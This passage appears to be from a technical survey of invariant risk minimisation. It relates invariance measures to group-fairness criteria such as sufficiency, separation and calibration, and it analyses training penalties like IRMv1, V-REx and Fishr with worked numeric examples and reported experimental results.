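| CORAL | marginal, covariance only | covariances are equal | no labels | 0 | 0 |
| Best probe, accuracy | marginal | no better than chance (50%) | no labels | 50% | 50% |
| Distance between class means | class-conditional, means only | means are equal within each class | labelled | 0 | 0.04 |
| CORAL within classes | class-conditional, covariance only | covariances are equal within each class | labelled | 0 | 0.020 |
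| Best probe given the label | class-conditional | no better than chance (50%) | labelled | 50% | 55% |

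## What the measures share with group fairness criteria

Fairness research uses many of the same measures under other names, with groups of people in place of hospitals or countries. The variable $A$ is a person's group, such as sex or race, and $R$ is the score a model gives that person, usually a probability. If each group counts as an environment, the three kinds of invariance become the three best-known fairness criteria.

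| Condition on the score | Name in work on invariance | Name in work on fairness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y\perp A\mid R$ | predictive invariance | sufficiency | the same score means the same chance of a positive label in every group |
| $R\perp A\mid Y$ | class-conditional invariance | separation | people with the same label get the same range of scores in every group |
| $R\perp A$ | marginal invariance | independence | scores have the same distribution in every group |

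For yes-or-no decisions, separation is called equalised odds and independence is called demographic parity. Creager and colleagues extend the list to training methods. They pair sufficiency with IRM, equalised odds with adversaries that see the label, and V-REx with fairness methods that equalise average loss across groups.

Research on fairness and research on invariance use the measures for different purposes. A fairness audit usually concerns groups that are already in the data, so the goal is a low violation in those groups. Someone who trains a model on three hospitals and uses it at a fourth needs the violation measured across the three as evidence about the fourth, where there is no data. A measure that works well for the audit can still be poor evidence about the fourth hospital.

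### From representations to scores

Fairness criteria apply to scores or decisions, while most work on invariance concerns representations. If $Z$ has the same distribution in every group, either overall or within each class, then so does any score computed from $Z$. Parikh and colleagues use this to show that marginal invariance of a representation implies demographic parity and that class-conditional invariance implies equalised odds, provided the final classifier and the decision threshold don't depend on the group.

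The converse implications don't hold. Demographic parity at one threshold only requires that the model make positive decisions at the same rate in each group. The scores behind those decisions can have quite different distributions across groups, and the representation can still contain information about group membership.

A score computed from $Z$ can fail to be sufficient even when $Z$ is predictively invariant. Suppose $Z$ records a symptom as mild, moderate or severe, and the risk of disease at these levels is 10%, 50% and 90% for both men and women. A score that labels both moderate and severe cases "high" discards the difference in risk between them. If 80% of the men with a high score are moderate cases, but only 20% of the women are, a high score means a 58% risk for men and an 82% risk for women. A score equal to the true risk at each value of $Z$ is sufficient, because men and women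 with the same score then have the same risk.

### Sufficiency and calibration by group

A score is sufficient if it means the same thing in every group, and calibrated by group if it also equals the true rate there. Some papers on fairness use "calibration" for both. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, keep them apart with two measures. Let $q$ be the predicted probability, $r(q)$ the true rate of positive labels among everyone with that score, and $r_A(q)$ the true rate within a person's own group. Then

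$$\mathrm{suf}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(q)-r_A(q)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{cal}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|q-r_A(q)\big|$$

The calibration gap is close to an average of each group's expected calibration error, computed without bins. For the overconfident shape predictor $0.9X_1$, the sufficiency gap is 0 and the calibration gap is 0.20. For the colour predictor $0.7X_2$, both gaps are 0.05. Creager and colleagues report a sufficiency gap of 0.1 for colour because they compare the two environments with each other instead of comparing each with the pooled data.

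They also state that the IRMv1 penalty minimises the sufficiency gap when the representation is a single number. This can't be true in general, because the zero-gradient predictor of Kamath and colleagues has an IRMv1 penalty of zero but a sufficiency gap of 0.011 and a calibration gap of 0.028.

Other papers name one criterion but measure another. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness as sufficiency but measures it by V-REx, the variance of the risks across environments, which can be above zero even for a perfectly sufficient score. Its simulation has 24 environments, each with two classes whose bell-shaped distributions shift position from one environment to the next. When the classes were well separated and the environments barely overlapped, fitting separate thresholds to blocks of neighbouring environments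 seemed to lower the error rate and make it more even across environments. This result concerns equal performance and does not show whether a score would mean the same thing in each environment.

### The impossibility theorems and the choice of penalty

The conflict between the criteria became widely known through a dispute over a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Liu and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that the score's false positive rate differed between black and white defendants, and its developer replied that the score was calibrated by race. Chouldechova and, independently, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that a score can be calibrated by group and satisfy separation only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Pleiss and colleagues later generalised the result. The compatibility results for representations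 follow from the same algebra.

An example with two groups of 1,000 people each shows how large the conflict is. The score is either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 | 400 ill, 100 healthy | 160 ill, 40 healthy |
| People with score 0.2 | 100 ill, 400 healthy | 160 ill, 640 healthy |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Ill people with score 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
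| Healthy people with score 0.8 | 20% | 6% |

If doctors treat everyone with a score of 0.8, they miss half of the ill people in group 2 and a fifth of those in group 1. Healthy people in group 1 are over three times as likely to be treated as healthy people in group 2. These differences arise even though the probabilities are correct, because illness is more common in group 1 and a larger share of both its ill and its healthy members have the high score.

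Choosing an invariance penalty therefore also means choosing a fairness criterion. The IRMv1 and CLOvE penalties push a score towards sufficiency, although IRMv1 does so only on average. Matching features within each class pushes it towards separation, and matching them overall pushes it towards independence. If base rates differ, adding a penalty for a second criterion can't bring both violations to zero unless the model becomes perfect or useless. It can only trade one violation against the other, so anyone who trains with one of these penalties should also report the measures for the other two criteria.

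The theorems apply to whole distributions of scores, so they don't fully constrain the decisions based on those scores. Parikh and colleagues cite work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showing that decisions based on calibrated scores can sometimes have equal error rates. Someone who only needs equal error rates at one threshold may not need to change the representation.

Liu and colleagues turn the conflict into a number. They measure separation by the average difference between a group's mean score and the overall mean score among people with the same label. For the best possible score that uses both the inputs and the group, this gap is at least

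$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\times\mathbb{E}\,\big|\pi_A-\pi\big|$$

where $\pi_A$ is the base rate in a person's group and $\pi$ is the overall base rate. The first factor is the share of the label's variance that nobody can predict, and the second is how much the base rates differ. If the two-valued score in the table is the best possible one, the factors are 0.66 and 0.09, so the bound is 0.060. The actual gap is also 0.060. Better training can't lower this bound, because neither factor depends on the model.

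### Why ordinary training nearly calibrates a model by group

Calibration by group often needs no penalty. Let $q^*(x,a)$ be the true probability of a positive label given the inputs and the group, and let $L^*$ be its risk. Liu and colleagues prove that for any score $q$ with risk $L(q)$,

$$\max\{\mathrm{suf},\mathrm{cal}\}\le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(q)-L^*}{\kappa}}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the loss and is 1 for the squared error $(q-Y)^2$. The difference $L(q)-L^*$ is the *excess risk*. A score that predicts almost as well as the best group-aware score has small excess risk, so it must be nearly calibrated in each group, whatever method produced it.

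For squared error and the calibration gap, the proof takes three steps:

1. The excess risk equals $\mathbb{E}[(q-q^*)^2]$.
2. Within a group, the true rate among people with score $q$ is the average of $q^*$ over those people. The calibration error at that score is therefore the average of $q-q^*$, in which positive and negative differences can cancel.
3. The average size of these errors is thus at most $\mathbb{E}|q-q^*|$, which is at most the square root of the excess risk.

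This gives $\mathrm{cal}\le\sqrt{L(q)-L^*}$, without the factor of 4. ERM on both bits has an excess risk of 0.0029, so the bound is 0.054, and its calibration gap is 0.043. The gap is small, but it covers only the two training environments, and at test this predictor is wrong nine times out of ten.

The bound for a single group is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of the data, so it is five times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up 25%. Liu and colleagues also construct problems in which, with $n$ training examples, the excess risk of ERM falls in proportion to $1/n$ but the calibration gap only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so no general theorem could remove the square root of the excess risk from the bound.

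They tested the idea with logistic regression on Adult, the set of 48,842 census records from which Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded. In a plot of true rates against scores, the 95% confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every tenth of the score range, and so did those for different races, though overlapping intervals are a lenient test. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, but the other census columns contain a lot of information about sex, so dropping the column for sex removed less than it might seem. As the training set grew, the sufficiency gap shrank while the separation gap did not.

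### Inputs that reveal the group

How close ERM can come to the group-aware score depends on whether the inputs reveal the group. Liu and colleagues split the excess risk for squared error into three parts. One comes from having too little data and shrinks as the data grow. Another comes from a model too simple to represent the best function of $X$. The last is

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_A(q^*\mid X)\big]$$

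which is how much the group would still change the prediction for someone whose inputs are already known. If the inputs determine the group, this part is zero. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the other two parts vanish as well, and the calibration gap goes to zero in every group in the training data.

The same conclusion follows directly. Suppose $A$ is a function of $X$, and let $q(X)=P(Y=1\mid X)$ be the best predictor on the pooled data. Conditioning on $A$ as well as $X$ changes nothing, so within any group the people with score $q$ have an average true probability of exactly $q$:

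$$P(Y=1\mid q,A)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid q,A\big]=q$$

This argument does not limit which features the predictor uses. A predictor that applies a separate rule to each group can rely on a spurious feature and still be perfectly calibrated in every observed group.

For example, if every image in the two-bit example also had a corner mark, like the markers on X-rays, showing which training environment it came from, ERM could weight colour correctly for each environment. When shape and colour disagreed, it would give the label indicated by colour a probability of 0.75 if the image had the first environment's mark and 0.57 if it had the second's.

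| | Marked predictor | $0.5X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, training | 0 | 0 |
| IRMv1 penalty and CLOvE, training | 0 | 0 |
| Total training risk | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy at test | 10% | 75% |
| Calibration gap at test, first mark | 0.71 | 0 |
| Calibration gap at test, second mark | 0.58 | 0 |

Both predictors have zero violation in training, and the marked one has the lower risk, so no penalty weight for IRMv1 or CLOvE would make training select the one that uses shape. V-REx would detect a violation because the marked predictor's risk differs between the two environments, but it would also penalize some good predictors for the same reason.

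Adult-Confounded shows the same failure. In its training set, 94% of men and 6% of women have high incomes, whatever their race, and the test set reverses these rates. A model that outputs the training rate for a person's sex is perfectly calibrated in every training group but is off by 88 percentage points in every test group.

So calibration by group doesn't by itself show that a model relies on features that will stay stable. It is stronger evidence when the model can't tell the groups apart, since one rule then has to fit them all. This is rarely the case with medical images. In the chest X-rays that Parikh and colleagues used, a probe recovered the patient's sex from an ordinary network's representation with an AUC of 0.98.

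Unconstrained learning tends towards calibration by group, so Liu and colleagues similarly argue that this calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only where one would already expect unconstrained learning to be fair. A score that gives every member of a group that group's average outcome is also calibrated by group, even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals within the group.

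### Multicalibration

Calibration for two or three broad groups can hide errors in smaller ones, such as older women. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration in a large family of overlapping groups at once. Formally, a function $h$ describes each group, with $h(X)=1$ for members and 0 for everyone else, and the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-q)\,h(X)\mid q\big]=0\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the family}$$

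A typical algorithm starts from a trained model and looks for a group and a score at which the average label differs from the score. It corrects the predictions there and repeats the search until it finds no more such cases.

If $h$ can take any value, it acts as a weight, and the requirement covers populations with a different mix of people. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) points out that good calibration over the whole population guarantees nothing once that mix changes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes applying the correction after training as a way to adapt a model to related populations without retraining. These guarantees cover changes in who appears in the data, but they assume that the chance of a positive label for given inputs stays the same, and spurious features break that assumption.

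If the groupings depend only on the inputs, multicalibration can't detect a spurious feature, however rich the family of groupings is, because the best pooled predictor $P(Y=1\mid X)$ satisfies the multicalibration requirement for every $h(X)$. In the two-bit example without marks, ERM on both bits yields that predictor.

Wu and colleagues remove this limitation by letting $h$ depend on the label as well as the inputs. For each environment $e$ they use the weight

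$$h_e(x,y)=\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution in that environment and $p$ is the pooled distribution. Weighting the pooled data by $h_e$ reproduces environment $e$, so the requirement becomes calibration within $e$. In the two-bit example, the first environment's weight is $0.9/0.85=1.06$ for images whose colour agrees with the label and $0.1/0.15=0.67$ for the others. No function of the image alone could assign these weights, because two identical images with different labels get different ones.

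Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration and predictive invariance are equivalent when there is one such grouping for each environment. If a one-to-one function of a representation is multicalibrated, it is the best predictor from that representation in every environment. Conversely, if a single function of the representation is the best predictor in every environment, it is multicalibrated. When invariance holds only approximately, it gives a weaker guarantee of multicalibration if one environment makes up a small share of the data. Unlike the earlier result of Wald and colleagues, the theorem also covers any set of possible target distributions, each with its own weight.

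A predictor that passes two groupings also passes every weighted sum of them, since the requirement is linear in $h$. In the original two-bit example, the test distribution at $\beta=0.9$ equals 8 times the training distribution at $\beta=0.2$ minus 7 times the one at $\beta=0.1$. Any predictor that uses only the two bits and is exactly calibrated in both training environments is therefore calibrated at test as well. Because the multipliers are large, small calibration errors in training can become large ones at test.

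Corner marks remove this protection. In training, the first mark appears only with $\beta=0.1$ and the second only with $\beta=0.2$, so no weighted sum of the two distributions contains images with the first mark and $\beta=0.9$. The weights $h_e$ also no longer depend on the label. With equal amounts of data, the weight for the first environment is 2 for images with the first mark and 0 for all others. The weights therefore group images using only the inputs, and $P(Y=1\mid X)$ always passes for such groupings. The equivalence theorem still holds, but both of the conditions it equates are now too easy to satisfy.

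A user can't avoid the problem by adding every conceivable grouping either. Wu and colleagues give the example of the grouping $h(x,y)=y$, which only a predictor that always predicts the label correctly could pass. Useful groupings have to be based on some belief about which shifts are possible.

### Calibration in groups that were not in the data

One way to exclude predictors that recognise the environment is to constrain more than calibration. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, do this and prove that the result is calibrated even in unseen environments, under conditions on how the environments vary. Their method keeps only representations for which two averages are the same in every training environment, for every allowed final classifier $u$:

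$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(Z)\,Y\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(Z)^2\big]$$

It then chooses the representation and classifier with the lowest training risk. The reason this works is visible in the squared error, which expands to

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[u(Z)Y]+\mathbb{E}_e[u(Z)^2]$$

The constraints fix the last two terms, and the first doesn't depend on the classifier. Switching classifiers therefore changes the risk by the same amount in every environment, so a classifier that is best in one environment is best in all of them. The marked predictor fails the test because its average of $fY$ is 0.68 in the first environment and 0.47 in the second.

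To extend this to new environments, Li and Zhang assume that the training environments are diverse enough that any representation that would break a constraint in some possible environment already breaks one in training. The method then finds the same solution as if it had seen every environment, and this solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk over the class of problems they consider. If the allowed classifiers also include the true average label given $Z$, the solution is calibrated in every environment, including unseen ones. In the worst case, ERM and training for the worst group do not achieve this calibration. With limited data, the method allows the two averages to differ by up to $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. With high probability, its risk in any environment is then at most $4\rho_1+2\rho_2$ above that of the ideal solution.

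The constraints are much stronger than predictive invariance, though. If $u$ can be any function, equal values of $\mathbb{E}_e[u(Z)^2]$ mean that $Z$ has the same distribution in every environment, which is marginal invariance. If $u$ can be a constant, equal values of $\mathbb{E}_e[u(Z)Y]$ mean equal base rates, so no representation would qualify on the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Like the constraint of Huh and Baidya, the method also rejects the true cause in the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues. The diversity condition refers to unobserved environments, so the training data can't confirm it.

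### Enforcing invariance on real data about people

Most work on fair representations has tried to achieve marginal invariance by removing information about the group. Parikh and colleagues compared this with class-conditional invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used Fair Normalizing Flows, a method that aligns the groups' distributions with invertible transformations, and trained new probes to measure how much information about the group remained.

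For their main results, Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. On Adult, this lowered the share of women with high incomes from 11% to 6%, compared with about 31% for men. The table gives results for ERM, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order, averaged over three runs. The parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts the positive class, and the equalised-odds gap is the difference between groups in error rates among people with the same label.

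| Task | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Dutch census, high-level job | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Communities, violent crime | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
| Taiwan, credit default | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
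| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every task, as the theory predicts. It also made error rates less equal on four of the five tabular datasets and lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on all five. The AUC fell most on the Dutch data, where men are three times as likely as women to have a positive label. Removing information about sex there also removed much of the information useful for predicting jobs.

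The harm to equalised odds is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. The gap fell on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. It also depends on the decision threshold, which Parikh and colleagues chose to balance the two kinds of error. With a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance reduced the gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, mainly because the model predicted a high income for few people in either group, and a model that predicts a high income for no one has no gap.

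In the table of averages, class-conditional invariance has smaller equalised-odds gaps on six of the seven tasks, with little loss of AUC. But the paper's run-by-run results for the tabular data disagree with these averages. For Adult, the gaps in individual runs are between 0.41 and 0.48, while the reported average is 0.08. The size of the advantage on the tabular data is therefore uncertain.

None of the methods removed all information about the group. After marginal alignment, probes recovered it with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Adversarial training hardly worked on the X-rays, where probes still identified sex with an AUC of about 0.95, even though the equalised-odds gaps were only 0.03 and 0.04. Small fairness gaps are therefore weak evidence that a representation is invariant.

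Experiments on the Dutch data suggest that a penalty on the score alone may be enough. Making only the score independent of sex gave about the same fairness results as aligning the whole representation, and a higher AUC (0.81 instead of 0.71). A penalty that takes less compute, matching only the average score within each class, did not work. It brought the difference in averages to zero, but with a strong penalty the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.055 to about 0.08, because the rest of the score distribution still differed by sex.

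Class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, but marginal invariance generally doesn't. Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap of the marginally invariant model rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalised-odds gap of the class-conditional model stayed low, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

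They did not test any method that aims at predictive invariance, so their conclusion that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness covers only two of the three kinds. The ERM results give some indirect evidence about the third. When positive examples are removed from one group, people with identical records have different chances of a positive label depending on their group. A model can correct for this only if it can infer the group.

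One useful measure is the difference between groups in how far the average prediction is from the base rate. On Adult and the two X-ray tasks, probes recovered sex from the ERM representation with an AUC of at least 0.93, and this difference was between 8% and 17% of the gap in base rates. On the other four tasks, where the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.79, it was between 43% and 62%. Seven tasks that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish a link, but the pattern fits the decomposition by Liu and colleagues. ERM was best calibrated by group where probes could best recover the group from its representation, and Parikh and colleagues found that its calibration also got worse once the groups' base rates changed.

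## Minimising violation during training

Any violation measure that changes smoothly with a model's weights can be used as a penalty, as in IRMv1. Training then minimises the average risk over the environments plus $\lambda$ times the violation. This objective can lead to an invariant predictor, a useless one or one that relies on colour. The outcome depends on when the penalty starts, how large $\lambda$ is and how many weights the network has.

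### One training run

A training run repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of the same size from each environment, so that every environment counts equally however much data it supplied.
2. Compute the average loss on each batch, and the violation from all the batches together.
3. Add $\lambda$ times the violation to the mean of the losses, and change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

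Wang and colleagues expanded V-REx in powers of a feature's weight. In their experiments on handwritten digits, each run had 2,000 updates, and each update used 128 images from each of four environments.

Many runs begin with a warm-up, during which $\lambda$ is small or zero. The two-bit example shows why this can matter for IRMv1. For $f=bX_1$, which uses only shape, the objective in each environment is, apart from a constant,

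$$\tfrac12\big(b-\tfrac12\big)^2+\lambda\,b^2\big(b-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

Both terms are zero at the right answer, $b=0.5$. But the penalty is also zero at $b=0$, and once $\lambda$ exceeds 16 the objective has a second local minimum near there. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, gradient descent from a positive $b$ below about 0.25 ends at about 0.0001, which is practically the zero predictor. Networks start with small random weights, so a large penalty from the first step can trap them near the zero predictor. After a warm-up, training continues from near the ERM solution, $0.29X_1+0.60X_2$, and gradient descent on the penalty leads from there to $0.5X_1$.

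The original Colored MNIST experiments followed such a schedule, with $\lambda$ at 1 for the early steps and usually far higher afterwards. V-REx has no such trap here, because its penalty on $bX_1$ is zero for every $b$. A warm-up can also be so long that the network memorises its training data, and most penalties then fall to zero before they have had any effect.

Choosing $\lambda$ without test data is harder than choosing the length of the warm-up. Accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments is usually highest at $\lambda=0$, so it is a poor guide. In the two-bit example, ERM scores 85% there and the shape predictor 75%. Holding out a whole environment can work better, but it needs at least three environments and the result depends on which one the user holds out. If colour is wrong 30% of the time in the held-out environment, ERM scores 70% and the user correctly chooses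 shape, but if colour is wrong only 15% of the time, ERM scores 85% and the user chooses colour. Taking the $\lambda$ with the lowest held-out violation doesn't solve the problem either, since it may select a constant predictor.

### Constraints and games instead of a penalty

A penalty with a finite $\lambda$ allows some violation. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, return to the original IRM constraint, which contains a separate minimisation for each environment. They replace each minimisation with the requirement that the derivative of the environment's risk with respect to the final classifier be zero. When the classifier is a single multiplier, this is the condition that IRMv1 turns into a penalty.

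Their algorithm gives each environment its own copy of the classifier. For each copy, it keeps one running total of the distance from the average and another of the remaining gradient. While a constraint is unmet, its total grows and increases the pressure to satisfy it, so no coefficient has to be very large. They designed the method for cases such as hospitals that contribute data to a shared model one after another, where no training step can compare two hospitals directly. After training on each hospital, the method keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights, and training on the next hospital penalises departures from it.

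Ahuja and colleagues treat the inner problems as a game between environments. Each environment $e$ has its own classifier $w^e$, but predictions in every environment use the average of all $m$ classifiers:

$$w^{\text{av}}=\frac1m\sum_e w^e$$

Training changes one classifier at a time, keeping the others fixed, to lower the risk in that classifier's own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no such change would lower that risk.

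"Invariant Risk Minimization Games" proves that if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, the averages of the environments' classifiers at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. Each environment can then make the average equal any allowed classifier by changing its own, whatever the others are. At equilibrium no environment can improve by doing this, so the average must already be optimal in every environment. Conversely, if one classifier is optimal in every environment, giving each environment a copy of it produces an equilibrium.

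With colour as the representation, the best average multiplier is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Suppose both classifiers' multipliers start at 0.7. The first moves to 0.9 to bring the average to 0.8, the second moves to 0.3 to bring it to 0.6, the first moves to 1.3, and so on. The average alternates between 0.8 and 0.6 while the two multipliers grow further apart without limit. With shape as the representation, the best average is 0.5 in both environments, so the multipliers stop changing after one move of the game.

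The game formulation has no $\lambda$, but training still has to find the right representation. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, one can skip that search and play the game on the raw inputs. Those assumptions cover only reversible representations, which discard nothing. The two-bit example has no equilibrium on its raw inputs, because the best linear predictor is $0.21X_1+0.71X_2$ in one environment and $0.35X_1+0.49X_2$ in the other. In their experiments, the game gave accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs.

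### What a penalty does as its weight grows

Wang and colleagues work out what happens to a single feature as $\lambda$ increases. They borrow the method from Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. In their analogy, $\lambda$ corresponds to temperature and the model's use of the feature to magnetism.

Suppose the representation multiplies a feature $X$ by $\varphi$ and the final classifier multiplies the result by $w$. The feature's weight in the prediction, its *loading*, is $b=w\varphi$. Let $a=\mathbb{E}[XY]$ be the feature's signal and $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment. Let $\mu$ be the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of all the weights. If $X^2$ averages 1, the objective with square loss is, apart from a constant,

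$$-a\,w\varphi+\tfrac12(1+\lambda_4\gamma)\,w^2\varphi^2+\tfrac12(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)\,\varphi^2+\tfrac12\mu\,w^2$$

The penalty with coefficient $\lambda_2$ is quadratic in the weights, and the one with $\lambda_4$ is quartic. Halving both weights cuts both the benefit of using the feature, $a\,w\varphi$, and the quadratic penalty to a quarter, but it cuts the quartic penalty to a sixteenth. A strong enough quadratic penalty therefore exceeds the benefit however small the weights are, and the feature disappears. A quartic penalty becomes negligible compared with the benefit as the weights shrink, so some of the feature always remains.

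To find the critical strength, ignore the fourth-power term. For a given $\varphi$ the best $w$ is $a\varphi/\mu$, and substituting it leaves

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma-\frac{a^2}{\mu}\Big)\varphi^2$$

If the bracket is positive, the lowest point is at $\varphi=0$. The feature therefore disappears when $\lambda_2$ reaches $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$. Keeping all the terms gives the loading at any strength, where negative values of the numerator count as zero:

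$$|b|=\frac{|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}}{1+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

With a weight decay of 0.1, a quadratic penalty removes a shortcut with signal 0.6 and sensitivity 1 at a penalty strength of $(3.6-0.1)/1=3.5$. It removes a stable feature with signal 0.5 and sensitivity 0.05 at a strength of $(2.5-0.1)/0.05=48$. Any strength between 3.5 and 48 therefore removes only the shortcut.

| Strength | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable |
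|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The stable feature shrinks too, so even inside this range a larger $\lambda$ has a cost.

The calculation treats each feature separately, but if both predict the same label, the stable feature already explains part of it, which leaves less signal for the shortcut. When the two are independent given the label, the shortcut disappears at a strength of about 2.3 instead of 3.5. This critical strength also depends heavily on weight decay. Halving $\mu$ to 0.05 raises the single-feature value from 3.5 to 7.15. Without weight decay, no finite strength removes the shortcut, because the network can make $\varphi$ tiny and $w$ huge while keeping their product the same.

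### Which penalties remove a feature

Wang and colleagues expand the common penalties in the same way. The table gives each penalty's leading term, the statistic that takes the place of $\gamma$ (up to a constant factor), and that statistic's values for shape and colour in the two-bit example.

| Penalty | Leading term | Statistic | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on means | quadratic | variance of $\mathbb{E}_e[X]$ across environments | 0 | 0 | removes |
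| CORAL on covariances | quartic | variance of the feature's variance | 0 | 0 | shrinks |
| IGA | quadratic | variance of $\mathbb{E}_e[XY]$ | 0 | 0.01 | removes |
| V-REx | quartic | variance of $\mathbb{E}_e[XY]$ | 0 | 0.01 | shrinks |
| Fishr | quartic | variance of the variance of $XY$ | 0 | 0.02 | shrinks |
| IRMv1 | quartic | average of $\mathbb{E}_e[XY]^2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | shrinks, with possible sudden drops |

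Several entries are conditional. CORAL has an additional quadratic term in implementations that also match means. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is usually quadratic if the means differ, but not otherwise. V-REx is quartic only if a model that ignores every feature has the same risk in all environments.

IGA and V-REx respond to the same property of colour, but IGA suppresses colour more strongly. With a weight decay of 0.1 and colour as the only feature, IGA removes colour completely at $\lambda=30$, while V-REx leaves a loading of 0.375 at $\lambda=30$ and 0.03 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. The two feature-matching penalties never affect colour, because its mean and variance are the same in both environments. A quadratic penalty removes whatever is unstable by its own statistic, which may be the wrong feature.

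The IRMv1 statistic doesn't measure a difference between environments. While loadings are small, its penalty shrinks every predictive feature, including shape, which a warm-up avoids. Higher-order terms reverse this shrinkage near the best loading and can also make the loading change abruptly as $\lambda$ grows.

### Tests of the theory

In simulations of the two-weight model, the signal at which training began to use a feature matched the prediction to within 0.000005. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the simulated model satisfies the theory's assumptions. Networks with one to three hidden layers showed the same broad patterns, but at different strengths. Training also slows near a critical strength, and the number of steps it needs is inversely proportional to the distance from that strength. A run that stops too early there can leave in place a shortcut that the penalty would eventually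 have removed.

Small samples can make stable features look unstable. In one simulation, the stable feature had the same true mean in every environment, but with 256 examples per environment its sample means differed enough to give it a measured sensitivity of 0.029, compared with 5.1 for the shortcut. With 8,192 examples, the stable feature's sensitivity fell to 0.0005. For the signals and weight decay in this simulation, the single-feature formula predicts that mean matching removes the shortcut at a strength of about 0.6, and the stable feature at about 56 with the smaller samples and 3,000 with the larger ones. As predicted, the trained models lost the stable feature at a lower strength when samples were small.

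The test closest to real images used grayscale digits with 25% label noise. A bright marker in the corner matched the label 85% of the time in training and 15% at test. The marker was also more common in some training environments than in others, so mean matching could detect it. In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images with the same label errors. In the other, each environment had its own set of similar digit images, a quarter as large.

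The table gives the remaining response to the marker relative to ERM, the AUC for recognising the true digit class, and the test AUC. Because of the label noise, a perfect digit classifier would have a test AUC of 0.75.

| Digits | Method | $\lambda$ | Marker response | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | ERM | 0 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| same | MMD on means | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
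| same | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| same | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| different | ERM | 0 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| different | V-REx | 1,000 | 9% | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| different | Fishr | 1,000,000 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The results for identical digits are close to ideal, but real hospitals don't share the same patients. With different digits, a tenfold increase in Fishr's $\lambda$ cut the marker response to 1%, but the digit AUC fell to 0.91 and the test AUC didn't improve. The rows are also selected from a scan over many strengths, so they show what each penalty can achieve with the right $\lambda$, which differs between penalties by factors of up to 1,000.

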